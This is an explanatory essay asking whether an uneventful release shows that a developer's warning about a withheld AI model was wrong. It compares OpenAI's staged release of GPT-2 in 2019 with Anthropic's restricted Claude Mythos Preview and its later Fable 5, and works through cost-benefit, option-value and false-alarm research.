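# Does an uneventful release show that the warning about a withheld AI model was wrong?

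## What it means for a warning about a withheld model to be wrong

AI companies normally start selling a new model, or publish it for anyone to download, soon after they finish testing it. Occasionally a developer has instead announced a model but withheld it, saying that people might use it to cause serious harm. Some months later, the developer releases the model, or a version with added protections, and nothing terrible seems to happen. Some observers think this shows that the warning was wrong. Others think it shows very little, because a real danger does not always lead to damage, and because the delay or the protections may have prevented it.

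*Precautionary withholding* means holding back all or part of a model because it might cause serious harm, before anyone has seen such harm. In a *staged release*, the developer releases the model in steps, by size or by group of users, and leaves time between steps to look for harm. A *quiet release* is one followed by a stated period in which nobody observes serious harm of the kind the warning described.

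### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word and can therefore write. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a system with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version, then released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A release can therefore seem "quiet" even if some misuse goes unnoticed.

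The second case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it only to eleven partner organisations and about 40 others, so that they could find and repair such flaws. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is a "Mythos-class" model, Anthropic's name for the tier above its Opus models, and its filters divert requests about hacking and some other subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic later took Fable 5 offline after a US export-control directive, described in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, and then restored it.

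The public never received Mythos Preview as it stood in April. Anthropic instead released a related model with safeguards nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that day that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months.

### What the developers wrote

To judge whether a warning was wrong, it helps to know what the warning was. Most people who remember the GPT-2 affair remember the phrase "too dangerous to release", which in 2019 came largely from the press. In the Guardian, Hern (2019) attributed the judgement to the model's creators but qualified it with "may" in *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release*. The next day, in the Independent, Cockburn (2019) dropped the "may" in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, although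 none of the OpenAI remarks Cockburn quoted went that far. TechCrunch's headline of 17 February, preserved in Bailey's *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*, described the model as "considered too dangerous to release" without specifying who considered it so.

OpenAI's own statement was milder. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", called its decision an experiment, and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was not completely sure the model was safe, but had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. Its representatives also said they were worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

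An uneventful year counts against the headline claim that "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release", because that claim is about the model. "We are not sure that GPT-2 is safe" describes what OpenAI knew in February 2019, so nothing that happened later could make it false. Anyone who judges the warning by the headline is therefore testing a bolder forecast than the one OpenAI made.

OpenAI was partly responsible for the bad headlines, however. It let selected journalists try the model, and The Next Web blamed it for sending reporters a single email that was half about one system and half about the ethics of releasing such systems at all. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still reports that OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and puts the phrase in quotation marks.

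In 2026 the headline was closer to the company's own text than it had been in 2019. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, states in a picture caption that Anthropic had at first deemed the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic's April announcement does not contain those words, but it is blunter than anything OpenAI wrote in 2019. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", and it said that safeguards had to come before any general release of models in this class.

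Even so, the warning was limited mainly to cyberattacks becoming more frequent and more destructive. In its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Anthropic gave a low rating to the catastrophic risks it tracks under its safety policy, such as new biological weapons. A footnote adds that this policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

### Four things that "wrong" can mean

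A person who calls such a warning wrong may be disputing the *capability claim*, the developer's statement about what the model can do. People can test this claim without releasing the model. Anthropic claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a body outside the company, reports a step up over earlier models and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Those tests needed no public release, and months without a disaster would neither strengthen nor weaken their results. Wide use can expose an inflated capability claim if thousands of customers find the model weak, but the evidence would then be what they saw the model do, not the absence of harm.

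More often, critics mean that the harm did not happen. They are disputing the *harm forecast*, a claim about what would happen if the developer released the model. A harm forecast requires more to be true than a capability claim does. Someone has to want to do the harm, find the model better for it than existing tools, and get past any defences the victims have. OpenAI's 2019 list of malicious uses included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam. GPT-2 could have been good enough for all of these and still have attracted no spammers if spam was already cheap to write. An uneventful release is more direct evidence about this sense of "wrong" than about any other, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the harm was according to the forecast. Both developers wrote "could" and gave no figure.

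The decision to withhold a model can be good or bad whether or not the forecast proves correct. A road authority that closes a mountain pass on a day with a one-in-ten chance of an avalanche has not made a mistake if no avalanche happens. A developer can also be right about the danger and still choose badly, if withholding the model does nothing to reduce it. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made a similar objection in 2019 that applies whether or not GPT-2 was harmless. The Decoder quotes Huyen's view that the staged release was not particularly useful because others could replicate the work so easily, though it might set a useful precedent.

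Judging a decision, unlike judging a forecast, also requires settling which facts the judge may use. An *ex ante* judgement uses only the information available when the developer decided, while an *ex post* judgement uses knowledge of how things turned out. In March 2025, OpenAI and its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disagreed about GPT-2 on roughly this point (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In a post on its approach to safety, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. Brundage, who had taken part in the release discussions, replied that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time. They disagreed about whether the caution had been disproportionate, and neither needed to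 claim that GPT-2 had done great damage.

Finally, the warning may have been right about the harm but wrong about its timing. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, told MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he thought would take "one or two years". His forecast was about the technology, not GPT-2 itself. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Clark argued that forecast harms do eventually arrive if the forecasters understand the technology, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of those harms. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

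A warning that comes too early is also a problem for the decision to withhold. A nine-month delay can prevent harm only if the harm would have come within those nine months, or if people use the time to prepare for what comes later. A developer that is five years early about the danger may therefore have held its model back for nothing, even if the forecast eventually comes true. Nor can a warning be defended as early indefinitely, because a forecast whose date can always move can never be shown wrong.

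An invented case shows how a warning can be wrong in one of these senses but not another. A developer reports that its new model writes fraudulent emails that deceive half of the people who read them. It predicts that losses from email fraud would double within six months of a release, and it holds the model back. A year later it releases the model unchanged, and over the next six months the losses stay flat. The prediction of a doubling has failed, at least for a release at that date. The claim about the emails may still be true, because criminals who already have cheap methods that work may see no reason to switch. Testing that claim would mean showing the emails to some readers, since fraud statistics don't measure how often these emails deceive the people who read them.

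### The release that did not happen

The words "at that date" add a further difficulty to the invented case. The developer warned about a release in one year, but the flat losses followed a release the next year. In the real cases too, the warning was about an early release without safeguards, but people observed a later release or one with safeguards. The release that did not happen is the *counterfactual release*, and nobody can observe its effects.

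The full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 differed mostly in timing from the February release that OpenAI had warned against. The full model came out with no protections, and anyone could download it. But by then the public had been arguing about machine-written text for nine months, and smaller versions had been available for much of that time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. People would have been less prepared for a release in February, but conditions would otherwise have been much the same.

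The gap is much wider for Mythos Preview. An April release would have made its hacking skills available to everyone while the flaws it had found were largely unrepaired. The June release came with filters, after Anthropic's partners had spent two months on repairs. On the day of the launch, Anthropic repeated its warning with a condition, writing that without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". If calm follows such a launch, the model may never have been very dangerous, or it may be dangerous and have safeguards that work. An uneventful Fable 5 release could therefore show less about the April warning than the uneventful release of November 2019 shows about the warning issued that February.

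Some evidence about what would have happened if a withheld model had been released is still available. A staged release is designed to provide a little of it, because each step publishes a weaker version of the model. In August 2019 OpenAI stated that malicious use of the model it was then publishing, about half the size of the full one, could change its plan for the rest. Other developers provide more evidence when they publish something comparable. Several months after the GPT-2 announcement, larger language models were publicly available, and The Decoder suggests that the feared harms failed to appear partly because such alternatives existed. That would explain why OpenAI's own release changed little. It would not explain why the alternatives caused no visible harm, and if they did cause none, that also counts against the warning.

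Even with such evidence, people can still disagree, and there are three main views. The first is that a quiet release refutes the warning, which was only exaggeration or salesmanship. A technology insider said much the same about Mythos in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, after the guarded version had appeared. The second, held by Brundage and others, is that caution must be judged by what the developer knew when it chose to be cautious. The third is that this defence cannot be proved wrong, because its supporters would treat harm as proof that the warning was right and attribute the absence of harm to precautions or luck.

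## The view that a quiet release refutes the warning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put this view bluntly in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written in June 2026 just after he received Anthropic's press release about Fable 5. He described a routine of "Scare, hype, release." By his account, Anthropic frightened the press in April and held hushed meetings in Washington about a model it would not release, and its valuation rose sharply. Two months later the world had not ended, Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on", and anyone willing to pay could use the model. Marcus thinks much the same people did this with GPT-2 in 2019. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of that model.

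Marcus makes three arguments: that a prediction failed, that the same people have raised such alarms before, and that they profit from doing so. Each depends on different evidence, and one could be sound even if the others are not.

### The failed prediction

When a developer warns that releasing a model could do serious damage, it gives people a reason to expect damage. If it then releases the model and nobody sees any, people will think less of the warning. The developer would surely have cited a disaster as proof that it was right, so it can hardly object when others cite an uneventful release as evidence that it was wrong.

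That is fair, but Marcus applied the test too early. During the two uneventful months he cites, only Anthropic's partners had the model, so even someone who fully believed the April warning would have expected a calm April and May. The test could only begin with the public release of Fable 5, and even then it is a doubtful test because Fable 5 has filters. The argument fits GPT-2 better, because OpenAI eventually released the full model without safeguards.

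Marcus's position in April was also milder than "the world has not ended" suggests. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". But he also wrote that it might wreak havoc even if it was unreliable outside fields like coding and mathematics, and he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". A calm period after a public release would support his bet that the danger was overstated. It would not show that there had been no danger, and he had not claimed that.

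### The record of past alarms

One quiet release may be luck, but if no harm follows the same kind of warning time after time, people have reason to trust the next one less. Marcus offers two cases, and the writer Louis Anslow added an older one in a June 2026 essay for the newsletter *Pessimists Archive*. Maier (2026), in *Before Mythos There Was SATAN*, retells Anslow's story and then argues with it.

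On 5 April 1995 two programmers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, published SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which anyone could download. It scanned a computer network and listed its known weaknesses. Farmer and Venema argued that administrators would finally fix their systems once they could see what attackers saw. Paul Cubbage of the research firm Dataquest compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses, and The Independent repeated a version of the comparison on the day SATAN came out. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, predicted that the internet was about to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". According to a magazine report that Anslow cites, Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics after the Justice Department threatened an investigation.

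Within weeks people had downloaded more than 10,000 copies, and the internet was not wrecked. Joshua Quittner of Time had predicted that it wouldn't be, comparing the fuss to an earlier virus panic that had fizzled.

Only two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, asked a security mailing list, "Hey, are we still here??" and announced that the internet had survived another hyped story. Two days of calm prove little, but Klaus also explained why he expected the calm to last. SATAN needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, and had crashed his own 16-megabyte machine, so he thought an administrator would notice an intruder running it. Leo Bicknell (1995) replied the same day that he agreed the story was hyped but disagreed with Klaus's logic.

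In one respect SATAN is a better test than GPT-2 or Mythos Preview, because the release that people feared took place in full and without safeguards, so its effects could be observed. Parker made a bold forecast with a near date, and it failed. Farmer's forecast was more modest. He said the release would cause "some serious damage to some people", and the survival of the internet does not refute that. The hopes for SATAN were also only partly met. When Farmer used it to audit websites in 1996, he found thousands that nobody had patched.

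Maier accepts that the language of 1995 and 2026 is similar, but thinks the tools differ. SATAN checked for a list of known problems and, according to its makers' description, *What SATAN Is* (1995), reported them "without actually exploiting them". A failed forecast about SATAN is therefore weak evidence about a model that reads unfamiliar code, finds flaws nobody has catalogued and writes working attacks. Maier adds that attackers in 2026 already use AI for such work, and cites a report by Anthropic of intrusions that went from a stolen developer token to full control of a cloud system in about three hours. Defenders cite this use of AI when they ask for access to the model, and Anthropic cites it when it restricts access.

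The warnings also came from different people. In 1995 outside experts and the press raised the alarm about SATAN, while its makers wanted to release it. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 raised the alarm about their own models. Using SATAN as evidence against Anthropic therefore blames Anthropic for Parker's mistake. Marcus avoids this problem by pointing to the same three people in both of his cases, but that leaves a record of only two warnings, and OpenAI had hedged the earlier one.

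Two warnings that come to nothing are also unsurprising if the danger was never likely. Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022) makes this point against people who dismiss a forecaster after one uneventful warning. If two warnings each concerned an independent one-in-twenty risk, both would come to nothing about nine times in ten.

This defence could excuse any number of false alarms, as Katja Grace recognises in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* Grace proposes collecting many predictions by a person or movement and scoring them, instead of denouncing each warning when the danger doesn't arrive. That would be a proper version of the track-record argument, but nobody can yet apply it to GPT-2 and Mythos Preview because neither developer attached a probability to its warning.

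### The motive to exaggerate

Marcus ends his June article by quoting the investor Charlie Munger: "show me the incentive and I’ll show you the outcome." A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that in April Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had earlier suggested a political motive. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) quotes his charge that Anthropic was using fear to capture its regulators, that is, to get rules written that suit the company.

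The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many academics in the field already thought OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to generate hype.

Howard wrote nine months before the full release of GPT-2, and Altman spoke seven weeks before Fable 5 came out, so the critics' case about motive was complete before either release. A calm release adds little to it. Marcus notes that Anthropic dropped its objection just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. That timing would fit a warning meant as advertising, but a sincere developer that had finished building its filters would also have released the model then.

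A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose Anthropic would have called Mythos Preview dangerous whether or not it was. Outsiders would then learn nothing about the danger from the announcement, and they would still have no reason to think the model safe. They would need evidence from someone with less to gain, such as the AI Security Institute's tests of the model's hacking skills. In April, Marcus quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from marketing. The friend concluded that governments should oversee releases, which is a sensible response to not knowing whether a danger is real.

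Some incentives also discourage alarm. Altman, who says the fear is marketing, sells competing models, and Anthropic gave up two months of general sales by withholding its model. Anthropic's rising valuation doesn't show whether its warnings were honest, because investors would pay more for a company with a very capable model either way.

Individual experts may have a motive to stay silent. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. The samples included AI researchers, and people were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning or had no objective evidence. These findings count against assuming that people in the field generally gain by issuing warnings,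 but they don't rule out a self-interested motive for Anthropic, which had a product to promote as well as a reputation to lose.

The argument about motive is stronger against the publicity than against the withholding, because a developer can hold a model back without first showing it to journalists. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had used a staged release for his own institute's text generator. Etzioni applauded OpenAI's intention to release GPT-2 gradually but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

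### What needless caution costs

If withholding a model had no downsides, a mistaken warning would matter much less. To work out what OpenAI's decision would do in practice, Howard first estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. An earlier model with a tenth as many parameters had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, so he assumed that GPT-2 would need eighty processors for a month. Renting ten servers for that month would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

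On these figures, withholding would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which Howard welcomed. It would also keep the model from small organisations that could not afford $100,000. But he most feared a foreign government trying to sway an election, and it could easily spend that much. Howard thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools to spot and answer disinformation, and that this would work best if many people had them. Withholding might therefore deprive defenders of the tools without stopping the most dangerous attacker. Even so, when it came to whether OpenAI should release the model, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He said that earlier release would bring earlier misuse, while later release would mean fewer defences and less understanding.

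The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also left open whether withholding was correct, but objected to how OpenAI had done it. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without detailed analysis, and had let a few journalists, but not independent researchers, use the full model. Outsiders therefore could not check the dangers or look for remedies. EFF also worried that if a respected laboratory could keep its work secret in the name of safety, others might do the same for convenience. It noted that computing power was already concentrating research in a few large laboratories.

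EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure," the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has repaired it. EFF pointed out that with machine-written fake news there was no maker to notify and no repair to wait for, and that OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

OpenAI later met part of this complaint by giving selected research institutions access to the full model. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built a public copy of GPT-2, still objected. Cohen told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that withholding slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best available detectors of their own output. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, credited the delay with making researchers discuss how to publish risky work, and he called the staged release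 a useful experiment.

The comparison with responsible disclosure suits Mythos Preview much better. Software makers can repair flaws in their products, and Anthropic's partners had the model for that purpose. Everyone else who runs a network had to do without it. Anslow wishes every network administrator could have Mythos as they once had SATAN, and quotes Farmer's 1995 phrase about tools kept "like magic swords, in the hands of ‘the computer gods’". Maier agrees that the phrase fits a private company that decides who gets access and can switch it off. But he objects that Anslow does not say what should replace this arrangement, and argues that publishing such a model for anyone to download would spread it much further than SATAN's 10,000 copies.

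None of these drawbacks of withholding the model depends on the warning being false. Small organisations went without GPT-2 for nine months whether or not it was dangerous. A quiet release matters here only because it makes the danger look smaller, which makes the drawbacks harder to justify.

### Whether false alarms use up trust

Critics often add that needless warnings make people less likely to believe a warning about a real danger. Researchers have measured something close to this, mostly with weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed, while holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between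 areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

That is a large effect, but the study did not measure whether people ignored warnings. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys to ask 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States whether they had taken protective action. They compared the answers with the share of tornado warnings in each person's county that had been false alarms, which averaged nearly nine in ten. That share did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Residents had little idea of the share and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The surveys rely on people's memories, so they do not overturn the casualty figures, but they cast doubt on the simplest explanation of them.

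An experiment can control how many false alarms people see. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full design. On each of 60 nights, a player could spend $1,000 of play money salting the roads or risk losing $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting paid off whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of a freeze reached a set threshold, which was 10% for some players and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. The final analysis included 354 students, and the results below cover those who received this advice.

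| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | False alarms | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance (1.00 = same choices as players without advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Players trusted and followed the aid less when it gave the most false alarms. But it also gave them worse advice, since salting at a 10% chance wastes money, so some of their disobedience was sensible. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers' conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

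Two other results bear on AI warnings. The best policy in the game, advising salt at a 20% chance of freezing, still produced a false alarm almost two times in three, so frequent false alarms do not by themselves show that a forecaster is too cautious. Telling players the probability of freezing also did more good than reducing false alarms. Among players advised at the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly recommends that agencies be open when they issue warnings, while accepting that frequent false alarms make people less likely to act over time.

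These findings apply only loosely to AI. The students saw dozens of forecasts and learned the result of each, but the public has seen only a handful of warnings about withheld models in seven years. Withholding a model may also prevent the harm, while a tornado warning has no effect on whether the tornado comes. The weather research makes it plausible that repeated AI alarms would reduce trust, but we can't estimate from it how fast.

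Politicians, at least, were still listening to warnings about AI in September 2026, three months after Marcus accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle". When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days (Fortune, 2026), and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. They might have responded even more strongly if there had been no earlier alarms. Coxon's resignation also made the warning harder to dismiss as an advertisement.

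## The view that caution should be judged by what was known at the time

Defenders of precautionary withholding accept that nothing terrible followed the full release of GPT-2, but deny that this settles whether OpenAI was right to wait. They think the decision should be judged by what OpenAI knew in February 2019. That standard alone would excuse any amount of caution, so they also need a rule for when the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks.

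### When withholding is worth its cost

Suppose a developer must either release a model now or withhold it for a while. Let p be the probability that releasing it now would lead to serious harm, and L the resulting loss. Let C be the total value given up by withholding the model, including lost sales, research and defensive work. Withholding seldom removes all of the danger, so let r be the share of L that it would prevent.

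If the developer releases now, the expected loss (the average over many such decisions) is p × L. If it withholds, it pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. Withholding is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × r × L > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C ÷ (r × L).

Suppose serious harm would mean a loss of 1,000 (L), in any unit of value, and withholding the model gives up 10 (C) but halves the expected loss (r = 0.5). Withholding is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%. If the chance is 5%, withholding prevents an expected loss of 25, so it is the right choice even though an immediate release would probably do no serious harm. A developer that withheld in a hundred such cases would give up 1,000 in total and prevent losses of about 2,500, but in about 95 of those cases critics could say that there had been nothing to worry about.

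If the chance of harm is only 1%, the same caution is a mistake, because it prevents an expected loss of 5 and causes a loss of 10. An immediate release would then be harmless 99 times in 100, but someone who sees only one case could hardly tell this from 95 times in 100. Whether caution is justified depends on the numbers that go into the calculation.

Judging caution by what was known at the time can therefore still go against the developer. It can also consider more than what the developer believed. A company that skipped a cheap test it could have run can't excuse itself by saying it didn't have the result. Nor can it justify its decision by how worried it felt if its own evidence pointed to a 1% risk.

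### What a delay is worth when it can be undone

A developer that withholds a model can release it later, but once it publishes the weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone can copy and run, it cannot get them back. The calculation so far leaves out this difference because it treats withholding as a final choice.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, explained why that asymmetry matters in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The owner of a forest can clear it next year instead of this year, but cannot restore it once it is cleared. If people are about to learn more about what the forest is worth, waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of clearing with preserving suggests. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis,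 defines the extra amount as the value of the information that a delay makes available. This value exists even for a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes and not about risk.

An invented example shows how this works for a model. A developer can publish the weights now, in six months, or never. The example covers one year, and the model brings benefits of 10 in each half-year that people have it. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it at either date causes a loss of 300.

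| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then publish | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Wait six months, find out whether the model is dangerous, publish only if it is safe | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

A developer that had to make a final decision now would publish, because publishing has an expected value of 5 and withholding has an expected value of 0. If six months will reveal whether the model is harmful, waiting is better than publishing now by 4.5. In 95% of cases, the wait ends with a release that harms nobody. Marcus mocked companies that raise an alarm about a model and then release it, but a company that was right to wait would usually do the same.

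The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. According to the OECD chapter, there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Suppose the six months of tests would catch only half of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm about a safe one. Waiting would then be worth 2.25, and the developer should publish at once. Waiting is the better choice in this example only if the tests catch at least 69% of dangerous models. A developer that cannot say what it expects to find out therefore has a weak argument for more time.

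Delay can also cause irreversible damage. In the chapter's example, a government that waits to act on climate change may avoid spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. Similarly, withholding a model that finds software flaws avoids publishing weights that nobody can recall, but a hospital may suffer a break-in that it cannot undo, through a flaw the model would have found. The value of waiting for information is also not always large. The chapter cites research on Costa Rica's forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth.

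Some kinds of release are harder to reverse than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic study of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), describes a range from staged access through hosted services to downloadable weights and fully open systems. GPT-2 ended up near the open end. Fable 5 is a hosted service, which Anthropic can switch off and did switch off for a time. Switching it off would not repair damage already done, but it would prevent more. The argument from irreversibility is therefore stronger for GPT-2's weights than for a hosted Mythos-class model, even though the later model is far more capable.

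### Learning from a partial release

A staged release lets a developer get information without giving up all the benefits in the meantime. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used what it learned from the smaller versions of GPT-2 to decide about the larger ones. OpenAI also hoped that the nine-month delay would give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. So the delay could raise r by showing OpenAI whether to stop and by leaving others better prepared if it went ahead.

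Suppose the developer in the two-period example can publish a harmless smaller version that brings benefits of 2 in each half-year. The developer then loses less by waiting, and the share of dangerous models it must detect falls from 69% to about 55%. A staged release can therefore be worthwhile even if the small model is a fairly poor guide to the large one. But if the small model is too weak to interest any spammer, its uneventful release provides almost no evidence about whether spammers would want the large one.

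In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman study a similar choice for a whole economy over decades. In their model, a new technology raises growth, and each sector can adopt it or keep the old one. The technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as it grows more confident.

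They illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster will ever come, and an average wait of 20 years if it does. Half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little of a very large future gain.

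The estimated chance of a disaster falls slowly as time passes without one, because this model assumes a disaster would take decades to arrive. On these figures, nine months without a disaster would lower the estimate from 20% to about 19.4%, and 20 years would lower it to about 8%. OpenAI was worried about spam and fake articles, which could have appeared much sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms tend to adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They show that a regulator can sometimes do better by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small, while allowing it in other sectors. Anthropic did something similar within a single product when it put filters on Fable 5.

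They assume, however, that society learns about the danger equally fast no matter how few people use the technology. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators instead learn about harms by watching people use AI in the real world, faster adoption is generally better, because problems come to light sooner and regulators can respond. The two cases differ in this respect, since Anthropic's partners could find out in private how good Mythos Preview was at attacking software, but private testing could not show whether spammers would bother with GPT-2.

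In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider two ways to learn about a technology. Expanding it reveals what it does but may be irreversible, while waiting may reveal its dangers more safely but delays the benefits. They assume that the firm may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. They prove that society gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows, if the regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. A staged release is similar, except that the developer sets its own limit.

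The same paper looks back at the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It says that "with the benefit of hindsight" the call "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is explicitly an ex post judgement. A fair ex ante judgement of the letter would have to estimate what the option of stopping later was worth in 2023, since by the paper's own argument restraint would have kept that option open.

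### Caution without probabilities

Nobody had a reliable estimate of p when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Some people think caution is justified anyway. They appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules from environmental policy about acting before the evidence is complete.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against possible serious or irreversible damage merely because they lack full scientific certainty. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the stronger Wingspread Declaration, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on the people who propose the activity. Under the strongest versions, nobody may proceed with an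 activity until scientific evidence shows that it will not cause damage.

Sunstein regards the weak versions of the precautionary principle as sensible and almost too obvious to dispute. They would rebut the claim that OpenAI should have released GPT-2 because it had no proof of harm, but they would not show that withholding it was right. A measure is cost-effective only if it prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks, and judging that again requires estimates of p, r, L and C.

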